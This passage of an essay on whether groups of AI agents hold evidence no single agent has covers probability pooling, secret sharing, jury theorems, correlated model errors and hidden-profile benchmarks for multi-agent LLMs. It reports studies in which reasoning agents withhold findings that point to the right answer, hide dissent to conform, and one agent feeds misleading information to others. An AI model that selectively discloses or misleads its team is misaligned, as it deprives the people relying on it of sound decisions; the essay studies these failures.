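In the last row, each reading lowers one model's probability only from 0.9 to 0.8, but the three readings together make it more likely than not that the valve is open.

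### When answers can stand in for evidence

Dietrich gives a formula for combining members' probabilities when their evidence is independent and they share a starting probability. For each possibility, we multiply the members' probabilities and divide by the starting probability once for every member after the first. Each member's answer includes the starting probability, so the division removes the extra copies. For the three models that start at 0.5, this gives 0.8³ ÷ 0.5² for "closed" and 0.2³ ÷ 0.5² for "open", a ratio of 64 to 1.

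The readings don't appear in the formula, so a group can sometimes combine its evidence without any component disclosing it. An engineer could get the numbers by asking each model for a probability before and after it reads its private file. But the engineer can't tell from the formula whether two files contain the same reading.

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, argue that the right way to combine opinions depends on whether the members have the same information. If the members do, and all give the same probability, the group should adopt it. If each member has private information, Dietrich and List propose that the group should reach the same result whether one member receives a piece of information before the opinions are combined or the whole group receives it afterwards.

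Averaging gives a different result depending on whether the system takes in a reading before or after averaging. Suppose three models are all at 0.5, and one gets a reading that moves it to 0.8. The average rises to 0.6, but if the system had averaged first and then taken in the reading, it would have reached 0.8. Dietrich and List prove that only rules that multiply the models' probabilities give the same result in either order. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* finds that any average giving weight to at least two forecasts is under-confident.

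Multiplying the components' odds can be wrong even when they have different data. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) uses the example of two experts who each see a coin of unknown bias come up heads and then give a probability of 2/3. If they saw the same flip, their combined probability should still be 2/3, but if they saw different flips, it should be higher. Suppose they saw different flips, are forecasting the next toss, and considered every bias equally likely at first. The probability of another head is then 3/4. Averaging their forecasts gives 2/3, which is too low, and multiplying their odds gives 4/5, which is too high. Multiplication requires the two flips to be independent given the result of the next toss, but they are independent only given the coin's bias.

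In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) tested a case that meets the requirement. Three language-model agents each saw a private sensor reading that was right 70 percent of the time, along with an inspection report that all three shared. If the inspection alone puts the odds of a fault at 4 to 1 and all three sensors indicate a fault, each agent's odds are about 9.3 to 1. Multiplying the three agents' odds gives about 813 to 1, which is too high because it counts the inspection three times. Dividing out the two extra copies leaves about 51 to 1, or a probability of 0.98. With this correction, the agents' probabilities gave exactly the right joint answer for all 32 patterns of readings, with both sizes of the Qwen model they tested.

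### A secret split between two components

In some cases the answers carry none of the relevant evidence. Suppose two components each hold an independent random bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1. A secret bit is the exclusive-or of the two, so it is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Whichever bit a component holds, the other is equally likely to match it or differ, so each component gives a probability of 0.5 that the secret is 1. Any average of these answers is 0.5, and Dietrich's formula also gives 0.5, even though the two bits together determine the secret.

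This example has the same structure as the control panel whose valve is closed exactly when two lights match. The agents in that example had no words for the lights, so they couldn't describe them to each other. Components that can report only how likely they think the secret is to be 1 are also unable to share their evidence, however many times they report that likelihood.

Kong and Schoenebeck (2022) call this a false consensus in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*. Two rational people who start from the same probabilities and take turns announcing their updated probabilities will eventually agree. With the exclusive-or, they agree on 0.5 immediately and learn nothing from each other's announcements. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that agreement reflects everyone's information when that information is independent given the outcome, as the sensor readings are. The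 two bits are independent, but not given the outcome, because anyone who knows the secret and one bit can work out the other bit.

Secret sharing, a technique in cryptography, deliberately uses this structure. To split a secret bit between two holders, a program gives one holder a random bit and gives the other the exclusive-or of that bit and the secret. Each share is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the secret is, so no amount of computing can extract the secret from one share. The exclusive-or of both shares is the secret. For three holders, the program gives two of them a random bit each and gives the third the exclusive-or of both random bits and the secret. Any two shares then reveal nothing about the secret. A longer secret, such as an encryption key, can be split one bit at a time.

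Secret sharing is the clearest example of the support claim because a single share doesn't change the probability of the secret at all, whereas agent A's fact in the pump case might at least make high pressure slightly more likely. But secret sharing is a poor example of the possession claim. Nobody would use it if handing out the shares already gave the holders knowledge of the secret.

Chu and Shen describe an everyday version, in which one agent knows which type of connector a customer ordered and another knows which type was delivered. If there are two equally likely types, each agent correctly reports a probability of 0.5 that the order and delivery match, and they can find out only by telling each other the types. Chu and Shen measure the loss by comparing the best possible predictions from perfectly accurate probability reports with the best possible predictions from the evidence itself.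 In this example the loss is one bit, which is all the information there was about whether the order and delivery match.

They then gave agents 60 cases that also involved capacity and temperature limits. Combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 cases, while forwarding the specifications to a language model gave it in all 60. The Qwen models' probabilities were exactly right, so better estimates would not have closed the gap. In another task, Chu and Shen varied how much information the probability reports should lose in theory, and the larger model's results were close to the prediction in all nine settings. These calculations were possible because the tasks were artificial and the probabilities were known, whereas in ordinary use nobody can calculate how much the answers leave out.

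### What a vote adds

In many ensembles, each component answers yes or no and the majority decides. The classic result about such votes is the Marquis de Condorcet's theorem of 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) presents a version in which voters choose between two options, are right or wrong independently of one another, and all have the same chance of being right, which is above one half. The probability that the majority is right then rises as the (odd) number of voters grows, and it approaches 1.

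For three voters who are each right 80 percent of the time, the probability that all three are right is 0.8³, or 0.512. The probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 0.384. So the majority is right with probability 0.896.

The figure of 0.985 for three models at 0.8 is consistent with 0.896, which is an average over unanimous and split votes. If both options are equally likely at the start and each model is equally reliable about both, a unanimous vote is right with probability 0.985 and a two-to-one vote with probability 0.8. A system that reports only the winning option discards this difference.

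Condorcet's theorem requires independent errors, and errors can be independent even when the evidence is the same. Someone who adds up a long column of figures three times and takes the most common total will probably do better than someone who adds it once. Repeating the sum gives her no new evidence, but she is unlikely to make the same mistake each time. An ensemble of models trained on the same data from different random starting weights works in much the same way. Each model makes some errors that the others don't, and voting cancels some of these, so accuracy rises without any new evidence. Higher accuracy than each of its models therefore doesn't show that an ensemble has combined evidence scattered among them.

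If the models make the same mistakes, the vote helps less. If all three always give the same answer, the majority is right 80 percent of the time, the same as each model alone. More realistically, some questions mislead all the models. Suppose each model is right 90 percent of the time on seven-eighths of the questions and 10 percent of the time on the rest, which still averages 80 percent. A vote of three is then right about 85.4 percent of the time. Adding models raises this further, but never past 87.5 percent, because a large ensemble will nearly always be wrong about the misleading questions.

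Such common causes are hard to avoid. *Jury Theorems* mentions shared evidence, shared concepts and shared distractions, which correlate votes even if no voter influences another. We can restore independence by considering only questions on which the shared evidence misleads in the same way, but the voters are usually wrong on those questions, which violates Condorcet's other premise. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010) therefore replace his theorem with one in which large crowds are fallible but still more reliable than small groups.

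A simple majority vote can also do worse than its best member when members differ in reliability. Goldman (2004), in *Group Knowledge Versus Group Rationality*, imagines a weather bureau with five forecasters who judge independently. Two are right 90 percent of the time and three are right 60 percent of the time. A simple majority is right 87.7 percent of the time, less often than either of the best two alone. The optimal weighted vote is right 92.7 percent of the time. It follows the two best forecasters when they agree and the majority of the other three when they don't.

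### How often language models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a question wrongly.

| Set of answers | Models | Same wrong option | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
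| Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face's leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models made more similar errors when they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. This makes it harder to get independent votes by combining the best models available. It also weakens a common check in which one model grades another's work. Kim and colleagues found that grading models overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too.

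Random choice is an easy baseline to exceed, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and might attract even people with separate educations. The measure also leaves out how often two models are wrong on the same question, which matters more for a yes-or-no vote.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closer to measuring that. It compares the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 1 would mean that the errors rise and fall together perfectly. If the three models' errors vary equally, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only about 15 percent, compared with two-thirds if the errors were uncorrelated. For human forecasters, the paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 from earlier research. The comparison with humans is only rough, because some sets of questions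 produce more surprises than others, and a surprise pushes everyone's error in the same direction.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of its questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent. The paper attributes the vote's poor result to correlated errors. When models answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. The paper suggests that the group in some sense knows the answers but that no voting rule can recover them.

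The figures do not fully support either conclusion. Goldman's forecasters make independent errors, yet their majority is still less accurate than the best forecaster, so unequal ability may explain part of the gap. The 98.4 percent figure is also less impressive than it looks, because if 15 programs guessed at random on four-option questions, at least one would be right about 98.7 percent of the time. That would not show that the group knew Colombian law. A group can use a right answer as evidence only if something picks it out from the other answers.

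### Evidence from training

So far, the models' evidence has come mostly from what they read while answering. Models can also differ in their training data, and engineers can combine such models in several ways. Training examples are evidence only in a loose sense, since a model may retain a pattern without retaining the examples that showed it.

In bagging, developers train each model on a random sample from one data set, then average the models' outputs or take a majority vote. They draw each sample with replacement, so some examples appear several times and others not at all. A sample as large as the original data set contains about 63 percent of its distinct examples. Three such samples together contain about 95 percent, so the models together have learned from more examples than any one of them. But averaging or voting combines only the models' conclusions. If a pattern shows up only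 when examples from two samples are examined together, no model will have learned it, and combining the models' answers won't reveal it. Bagging helps mainly by canceling errors that come from which examples happened to be in each sample.

Combining models adds more evidence when they were trained on separate private data. Suppose three hospitals each train a model on their own patients to predict how a new patient will respond to a drug. The hospitals are like the experts who saw different flips of one coin. Together, their records justify more confidence than any one hospital's records do, but neither averaging the predictions nor multiplying the odds will generally give the right amount. To work out the right amount, someone needs to know how many patients each hospital treated and how they responded.

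Records can also be split the way secret sharing splits a secret, so that neither part alone helps predict an outcome. Suppose a pharmacy knows which of two drugs each patient takes, and a laboratory knows which of two gene variants each patient has. Patients have a side effect if they take drug 1 and have variant 1, or take drug 2 and have variant 2. If all four combinations are equally common, half the patients on each drug have the side effect, and so do half of those with each variant. A model trained on only the pharmacy's records or only the laboratory's will therefore always predict a 0.5 probability of the side effect.

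Federated learning trains one model on data that stays with several holders. A server sends out the model's current weights, each holder computes how its own data would change them, and the server averages the changes and repeats the process. If each holder takes a single step using all its data, and the server counts each holder's change in proportion to its number of examples, the average is exactly the step that training on the combined data would have produced. If holders take more steps between averages, the result is only approximately the same. So hospitals can train a model on all their data without revealing their records. But the result is one model, so whatever it learns is held by a single component, as with the collector. Federated learning in its usual form also requires each holder to have complete examples, so it wouldn't help the pharmacy and the laboratory.

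A mixture-of-experts model combines its experts' outputs partway through the computation, so later layers can compute a conclusion from the outputs of two experts. This makes it more like one model using its parts than like an ensemble.

### Is a reliable vote enough?

Perhaps a group can be justified without combining its evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines process reliabilism as the view that a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process formed it. Goldman takes knowledge to be true belief reached by a reliable method. If an ensemble's votes are nearly always right, a reliabilist can count its conclusion as justified whether the models had separate evidence, shared evidence or merely different quirks. This explains why it makes sense to trust an ensemble whose models all learned from the same data.

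Reliabilism might even support the possession claim. Suppose a justified belief requires a probability of at least 0.95, and every justified belief is evidence. Three models that each assign 0.8 to the valve being closed fall short, but their unanimous vote reaches 0.985 if their readings were independent. If the program that counts the votes has no beliefs of its own, the system would have evidence that the valve is closed and no component would. On E=K, the system would also have to know that the valve is closed, and many philosophers doubt that a high probability is enough for knowledge. Someone with one ticket in a large lottery doesn't know that it will lose, although it almost certainly will.

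The reply doesn't cover questions like the exclusive-or of two bits, where voting is no better than tossing a coin. There the group has to combine its evidence before reliabilism can give it a justified belief. It is also unclear which questions we should use to measure reliability, a difficulty called the generality problem. When one question in eight misleads every model, a vote of three models is right 97 percent of the time on ordinary questions, 3 percent on misleading ones and 85 percent overall. One reason to use the overall figure is that the system can't tell which kind of question it faces. But an engineer who later finds that the question was misleading may well judge the belief differently.

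The case of the ten detectives who all blame Bill, although their combined evidence clears him, is harder for a reliabilist. If such teams are usually right, their belief comes from a reliable process. Most reliabilists would add that a belief loses its justification if the believer has a defeater, and the alibi evidence scattered among the detectives looks like one. But it defeats the team's belief only if evidence that no detective has put together can count against that belief, so the reliabilist still needs an account of which evidence a group has.

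## Do groups of language-model agents use evidence spread among them?

Since the 1980s, psychologists have put real groups in much the same position as the ten invented detectives who all blame Bill. In a hidden-profile task, the facts known to every member favour one option, but the full set of facts favours another. Members can find the better option only by telling one another what they know. Researchers now give these tasks to groups of language-model agents.

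*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) introduced the design with a small example. Three people have to choose between A and B. Of eleven equally convincing facts, seven favour A and four favour B.

| Member | Facts for A | Facts for B |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Y | 1, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Z | 1, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| All three | 1 to 7 | 1 to 4 |

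Each member has three facts for A and the same four facts for B, so each starts out preferring B. Together they have seven facts for A and only those four for B, so a discussion could only add to the case for A.

### Students choose a president

Stasser and Titus asked groups of four students to pick the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points, while B and C had four each. In some groups, every student read everything. In the others, each student read only two of A's good points but all four of his bad ones, although the group together had the complete profiles. Stasser and Titus warned all the students that others in their group might have read different things.

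Candidate A won in 83 percent of the 18 groups that read everything but in only 18 percent of the 38 groups with divided information. In one version, the divided facts made B look best to most students, and support for B rose from 61 percent before the discussion to 75 percent after. The seven groups with divided information that chose A each began with at least two members who preferred him.

The students also listed what they remembered about the candidates before and after the discussion. In the groups with divided information, discussion improved their recall of the winner's good points, which most of them had read beforehand, but didn't noticeably improve their recall of his bad points, which other members could have told them.

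Stasser and Titus explain this partly by chance. Suppose each of three members mentions any fact she knows with probability 0.4. A fact that only one member knows then comes up with probability 0.4, but a fact that all three know comes up with probability 1 − 0.6³, or about 0.78. People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer, and in a hidden-profile task everyone knows most of those facts.

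In a later study, *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three people decided which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more of their discussion on facts that all three members had, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* (Stasser and Stewart) used a murder mystery to test whether groups overlook fewer unshared facts when they believe they have enough evidence to solve the case.

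### Four agents plan an evacuation

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks for language models. In one task, four agents play the leaders of a village that has to evacuate to West City, East Town or North Hill. All four are told that West City's hotels are ready and well supplied, that East Town offers shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also gets one fact that the others don't have.

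- *Agent 1.* The river is just below the level of the bridge to West City.
- *Agent 2.* A dam upstream is about to release water.
- *Agent 3.* A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town.
- *Agent 4.* A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

The first two facts together show that the bridge is about to flood, and the other two suggest that the tunnel is blocked. That leaves North Hill, which also has a driveway. As in the pump example, no agent can rule anything out from its own fact alone.

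Most of the tasks have four agents and a few have three. The agents take turns writing a sentence or two, and nobody tells them that their information differs. Each agent votes before and after the discussion, and the score is the proportion of agents that vote for the right option. Li and colleagues tested 15 models, running each task ten times per model, and compared the groups with single agents that received all the facts. They also gave three of the tasks to 96 people in groups of four, who chatted for 15 minutes and earned money for a correct answer.

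| | Before discussion | After discussion | Individuals given everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, three tasks | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1, same three tasks | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
| 15 models, all 65 tasks | 8.2% to 21.7% | 30.1% on average | 80.7% on average |

On the three tasks that both attempted, discussion closed about 54 percent of the gap for people and 31 percent for GPT-4.1. People did worse than GPT-4.1 when they had all the facts, but they were better at getting the facts from one another. This comparison is rough because there were only 24 human groups.

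Results varied widely between models. Gemini-2.5-Pro reached 67.1 percent after discussion, compared with 98.1 percent when a single agent had all the evidence, while GPT-5-Nano gained nothing from discussion. Models that reasoned better alone didn't reliably do better in groups.

Part of the gap comes from how Li and colleagues chose the tasks. They had GPT-4.1 write 200 candidates and kept only the 57 on which GPT-4.1 agents were right at least 80 percent of the time with all the facts and at most 20 percent of the time with divided facts and no discussion. This selection built in low scores before discussion and high scores with full information. The finding is that the agents closed little of that difference by talking.

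The models in this comparison date from 2025. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, tested nine models in August and September 2026, including Gemini 3.8 Flash. They used HiddenBench, two other adapted benchmarks and 120 tasks of their own, in which five agents on a hiring panel choose between two candidates. The better candidate is the one with more positive findings.

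In the hardest version of the hiring task, every agent sees a briefing with three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. Each agent also has one private finding for the weaker candidate and two for the stronger. Each agent therefore has four findings for the weaker candidate and three for the stronger, while the panel as a whole has eight for the weaker and eleven for the stronger. In each of three rounds of discussion, an agent recommends a candidate and may reveal one private finding, but it can't argue its case. Discussion helped a lot on HiddenBench but much less on the two other adapted benchmarks.

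### Facts that nobody mentions

A group can fail to use a fact because no agent states it, because the others ignore it, or because they understand it but don't combine it with the evidence they already have. A wrong answer doesn't show which of these happened, so researchers have to intervene in the discussion or read its logs to find out.

Li and colleagues changed how the agents communicated in 18 of their tasks. In one test, each agent had to state everything it knew in its first message. In another, a "secretary" agent summarised in every round what the others had disclosed so far. They also tried a structured discussion in which, for two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting.

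| Discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| With a secretary | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Structured | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent states everything first | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Once all the facts had been shared, both models nearly always chose correctly. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents can combine facts but fail to bring them up. This conclusion fits GPT-4.1 better than Gemini-2.5-Flash. A secretary adds no facts of its own, yet it helped Gemini a lot, which suggests that Gemini agents had often stated useful facts that the others overlooked. The summaries may also have led the agents to notice what was missing and add it.

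These gains may be larger than they would be on typical tasks. With ordinary discussion, Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 55.0 percent on the full set of 65 tasks but 17.3 percent on these 18, which left more room for improvement.

Telling agents to share information helps less. On the three tasks that people also attempted, telling GPT-4.1 agents that their information might differ raised their score from 23.3 to 36.7 percent, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7 percent. The score was highest with 15 rounds of discussion and fell to 13.3 percent with 20. Larger groups tended to gain less from discussion. Groups of three improved by 34.8 percentage points and groups of seven by 0.6, but they worked on different tasks, so size may not explain the whole difference.

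Even two agents may not tell each other everything. In *AsymPuzl* (2025), two agents each have part of the information needed to solve a puzzle. They could share all of it, but most agents don't by default.

Agents' existing preferences also affect what they leave out. Mansuri and colleagues found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, tend to reveal findings that support their own choice and withhold those that point to the right one. The students' discussions had the same bias. On the hiring panel, an agent that prefers the weaker candidate is likely to reveal the one private finding in that candidate's favour and withhold the two that would help the panel choose correctly.

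### Facts that the others ignore

Mansuri and colleagues measured the sharing and the use of evidence separately. The pooling rate is how often agents reveal enough evidence to determine the right answer. The utilisation rate is how often the team answers correctly when they have done so. Teams almost never answer correctly without enough shared evidence, so their accuracy is roughly the product of the two rates. For example, a team that reveals enough evidence in 60 percent of rounds and answers correctly in half of those will have an accuracy of about 30 percent.

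GPT-4o-mini, the weaker model, had a higher pooling rate than the reasoning models but a lower utilisation rate. It still gained more from discussion, because the reasoning models used the pooled evidence well but too often failed to pool the decisive findings. A low utilisation rate doesn't show exactly what went wrong. An agent on the hiring panel could ignore a colleague's finding, or notice it and miscount.

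Agents may also disregard evidence because they go along with the majority. Mansuri and colleagues model this with three quantities.

- *Withholding, c.* The probability that an agent that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer instead of its own.
- *Internalisation, a.* The probability that an agent that has done this also adopts the majority's answer in private.
- *Net correction, γ.* How much more often open disagreement moves agents from a wrong answer to a right one than the other way round.

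Suppose nearly everyone on a team is wrong at first. In each round, the small group of agents with the right answer loses members through conformity at a rate of *ca* and gains members through open disagreement at a rate of (1 − *c*)*γ*. The group grows only if *c* is below *γ* ÷ (*γ* + *a*). If *a* is 0.5 and *γ* is 0.6, the team can recover from a wrong majority only if agents hide their disagreement less than about 55 percent of the time. If agents always adopted the answers they stated, so that *a* was 1, this threshold would fall to about 38 percent.

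To estimate these quantities, Mansuri and colleagues asked each agent in every round for an answer hidden from the rest of the team. They treat this answer as a measurement and don't claim that it is what the agent believes. As the model predicts, teams whose withholding was further above the threshold gained less from discussion, on the hiring task and on HiddenBench. The pattern also held on a medical benchmark but was unclear on one that required agents to chain facts from several documents.

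Agents withheld less when told that a lone correct dissent was worth more than agreement, and more when told to value cohesion. Switching off a model's reasoning also increased the gain from discussion, mainly because the agents adopted the majority's answer less often. But forcing agents never to withhold clearly helped only one of four models. The other three already gave nearly the same answers in public and in private, so they had little hidden disagreement.

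The model represents which agents have the right answer but not which facts each agent has. Mansuri and colleagues report that it underestimates how often teams recover from a wrong majority, and that these recoveries happen when agents reveal hidden findings. A new finding gives the other agents a reason to change their minds, not just the knowledge that someone disagrees.

Some designers therefore appoint a dissenter. When Li and colleagues told one of four GPT-4.1 agents to argue against the others, the group's accuracy on three tasks rose from 23.3 to 49.2 percent. The same change lowered the accuracy of Gemini-2.5-Flash groups from 88.9 to 30.6 percent. Without a dissenter, the Gemini groups usually found the right answer on those tasks, so the dissenter was mostly arguing against it.

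### Facts that agents receive and fail to combine

*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents more to compute than HiddenBench, which requires only a handful of facts and a little reasoning by elimination. Its 30 tasks include finding the largest number in a data set, calculating running totals and sorting a list. A program divides the data equally among 2 to 100 agents, which can message one another, broadcast to everyone or read and write shared files. The agents decide what to share and with whom. The score is the proportion of agents that submit exactly the right answer.

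Averaged over all settings, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 36.9 percent, GPT-OSS-120B 16.9 percent and Qwen3-Next 8.2 percent. Liu and colleagues also gave a single agent all the data. The results below are for GPT-OSS-120B on the simplest tasks, where one agent can collect partial results, and on the hardest, where every agent may need data from every other.

| Agents sharing the data | Simplest: one agent with everything | Simplest: team | Hardest: one agent with everything | Hardest: team |
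|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7% | 82.0% | 80.0% | 41.0% |
| 10 | 76.7% | 51.3% | 60.0% | 9.0% |
| 50 | 33.3% | 18.0% | 26.7% | 0.0% |

The amount of data grows with the number of agents, so the single agent also does worse further down the table. But it always beats the team, and on the hardest tasks, dividing the data between just two agents cuts accuracy by almost half.

A team gets full marks on Silo-Bench only if every agent submits the right answer, but any score above zero means that some agents did. The pump system would need only one agent to work out that the pipe was over its limit, provided that agent could stop the pump.

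Liu and colleagues examined the logs of about 300 runs to find out what had gone wrong. In 37 percent, agents submitted an answer before hearing from enough of the others. One agent in a group of 100 did so after contacting only 28 others. In 30 percent, agents gave different answers from one another, and in 29 percent they received all the data but calculated wrongly. These problems often occurred together. In one run, 100 agents had to compute a checksum using exclusive-or, the operation used in secret sharing, and submitted 12 different answers.

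The calculation errors are the clearest cases of agents having the facts but not combining them, because the logs record the data arriving. Liu and colleagues also infer, less convincingly, that the agents had nearly all the information they needed because DeepSeek-V3.1 got 62.0 percent for exact answers on the simplest tasks but 88.0 percent for partial correctness. On those tasks, an answer is partially correct if it falls within a certain distance of the right one, so an agent that had missed a few numbers could still come close.

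Adding a collector does not always help. In some Silo-Bench runs, one agent began gathering everyone's data without being told to. This suits finding the largest number, because each agent has to send only one number. On the hardest tasks it made the results worse, and Liu and colleagues think the collecting agent had too much data to process.

### Right answers that don't depend on the scattered facts

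A group can also answer correctly without using most of its members' evidence. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answers, Wrong States*, divided the facts of medical cases and disasters among agents and gave one agent misleading information. Across seven models and three settings, the systems averaged 64.7 percent on answering the question correctly, 43.1 percent on reconstructing the true facts of the case, and 14.3 percent on identifying the misleading agent.

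In one of the medical settings, the information given to every agent was enough to answer the question. GPT-5 answered 86.2 percent of these questions correctly but scored only 33.2 percent on reconstructing the facts. Correct answers in this setting are therefore poor evidence that the agents pooled information. A hidden-profile task avoids this problem because its shared facts point to the wrong option.

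Wan and colleagues also divided the facts without adding any misleading information. Reconstruction was about 34 percent lower than in a system that had all the facts, but correct answers were only 7 to 12 percent lower. The missing facts may still matter later. A system that only has to decide whether to stop a pump could decide correctly even if its log gave the wrong position for a valve that didn't affect that decision, and nobody would notice the error until a later decision depended on that valve.

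The proposed remedy, ReGround, looks for conflicts between agents and asks the other agents for evidence about each conflict. It then removes shared claims that the trusted agents don't support, and answers only from what remains. Correct answers rose by 17.6 percent on average relative to ordinary collaboration, and reconstruction scores by 82.9 percent. Scores for identifying the misleading agent roughly quadrupled, though from a very low starting point. Unlike telling agents to share everything, ReGround deals with false evidence, but it depends on enough honest agents having facts that bear on the false claim.

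### Who has the evidence after a discussion?

The experiments give good reason to think that evidence spread among agents can affect what a group does. HiddenBench agents rarely choose correctly from their own facts alone, do better after talking, and do very well when all of them must disclose all their facts. Talking alone doesn't seem to explain the improvement, because *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) reports that discussion among forecasting agents brings little measurable benefit when they all have the same evidence. It recommends giving agents different evidence, but warns that agents with poor or outdated documents may become confident in wrong conclusions.

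None of this establishes the possession claim, that a group has evidence which no component has. At the start of a HiddenBench task, the agents are in the same position as the pump agents with an unused link. If the discussion goes well, the agents learn one another's facts and work out that the bridge is about to flood, which makes each of them a collector. The score counts individual agents' votes, so a high score means that many components have reached the conclusion and the group no longer has any evidence that they lack.

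A low accuracy score also can't show whether unused evidence counts as the group's, because people on both sides of that question would expect the same votes. Someone who accepts pooled evidence can say that the evacuation group had evidence against West City from the start and failed to use it, while someone who accepts the doxastic constraint can say that the group never had this evidence because it never took in the facts.

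A better test of the possession claim would need a system whose output depended on every scattered fact, but in which no agent could give the conclusion when asked privately. Experimenters could question the agents privately, as Mansuri and colleagues did, and change one hidden fact at a time to see whether the output changed. Passing this test would rule out an ordinary collector, but it would not prove that the system had evidence, because the direct trigger would pass too.

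### When an outsider does the combining

Privacy researchers worry about the opposite problem, that scattered information will be combined when it shouldn't be. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) examines systems in which each agent's answer is harmless by itself, but someone who collects the answers can infer something private that no agent revealed.

Suppose a company has three agents that answer questions from staff. One gives the employee number that goes with a name. Another gives the dates on which the employee with a given number was absent, without names or reasons. A third gives the opening days of the company's clinics, including a cancer clinic that opens every other Tuesday. Someone who asks all three might discover that a colleague has been away on exactly those Tuesdays. None of the agents has a record of her health, and each answer reveals little on its own, but together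 they give the questioner good reason to suspect that she is ill.

This is another example of the support claim, but the questioner, a collector outside the group, combines the evidence, and the agents may never communicate with each other. The leak therefore shows what someone could learn from the agents, but gives no reason to think that the group had already learned it. HiddenBench groups often fail to combine their facts even when they are trying to, so an outsider who asks a few well-chosen questions may learn more from a group of agents than the group works out for itself.

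*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* proposes two defences. In one, each agent considers what the questioner might be trying to find out. In the other, the agents discuss a risky question and vote on whether to block it. The vote is likely to work best if the agents know what the others have already disclosed, since the clinic's opening days look harmless to an agent that hasn't heard about the absences. But agents that compare their answers in this way could work out that the colleague is probably ill, so the company may have to let its own agents reach the conclusion it wants to keep from an outsider.

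## Must the system be able to reach the evidence and act on it?

Someone who asks a company's three agents the right questions can learn that a colleague is probably ill, although the agents have never compared their answers. One could say that the company's system had this evidence all along, because it was there to find. One could also say that the system had the evidence only once something had combined the answers, or only if the system could then act on it. The pump agents with an unused link raise the same issue.

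### A discovery that everyone has forgotten

Alexander Bird thinks a group can know something that none of its members has in mind, as long as they could look it up. In his main example, which Carter quotes in *Group Knowledge and Epistemic Defeat*, a scientist called Dr N. makes a discovery in a field that attracts little interest and publishes it in a peer-reviewed journal. A few years later, Dr N. has died, and everyone else who read the paper has died or forgotten it. Later still, Professor O. finds the paper through an index and cites it, and other scientists begin to use it. Bird says the scientific community knew the result all along, even while no living person was aware of it.

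Bird contrasts Dr N. with Dr Q., a recluse who makes a discovery and dies without publishing it. Dr Q. knew her result, but the scientific community never did. In *Social Knowledge and Supervenience Revisited*, Povich endorses Jennifer Lackey's reconstruction of the account behind these verdicts. On this reconstruction, a community knows *p* if and only if *p* is true, the relevant members have access to the information, and the community meets three conditions.

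- *Propositional outputs.* The community characteristically produces claims that can be true or false, such as those in journal articles.
- *Truth-filtering.* It has mechanisms, such as peer review, whose function is to make these claims more likely to be true.
- *Use.* The claims feed into what the community does or into its further thinking.

On this account, an AI system could easily have evidence that no component has. Suppose an agent tested the pipe last year and found that one of its joints is weak. Another agent checked the result and filed it in an archive that later agents can search. Both agents' sessions have ended, and no running agent has read the entry. Neither the archive nor any running agent has the evidence. But if Bird is right about Dr N., the system knows that the joint is weak, and on E=K this is part of its evidence.

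Lackey replies that Bird confuses knowing something with being in a position to know it. Suppose an unopened letter on her desk contains a friend's confession to a crime. She could learn of the crime by reading the letter, but until she does, she doesn't know that her friend committed it, and it would be bizarre for her to report him to the police. Lackey says that a scientific community likewise doesn't know about a discovery in its journals if no living scientist has read about it.

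Povich objects that this comparison assumes what is in dispute. If the community already knows Dr N.'s result, the paper is more like a memory that a person isn't thinking about than like an unopened letter. A person still knows her own address while she is thinking about something else.

The comparison with memory has some merit, because Dr N.'s referees and readers did once take in the result, whereas Lackey has never taken in the letter. It helps less with the unused link. Each agent has taken in its own facts, so *a*, *b* and *c* might be like memories. But no agent has ever concluded that the pipe is over its limit, so the system has no such conclusion to remember.

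### The lemonade company's password

Koscholke gives an example in which a group supposedly knows a conclusion that nobody has drawn. Mrs Smith, the founder of a lemonade company, protects her secret recipe with a password that has as many characters as the company has employees. She wants the recipe to become public only if the whole group decides to reveal it. If there were three employees and the password were K7M, she would tell them the following.

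- *Employee 1.* The first character is K.
- *Employee 2.* If the first character is K, the second is 7.
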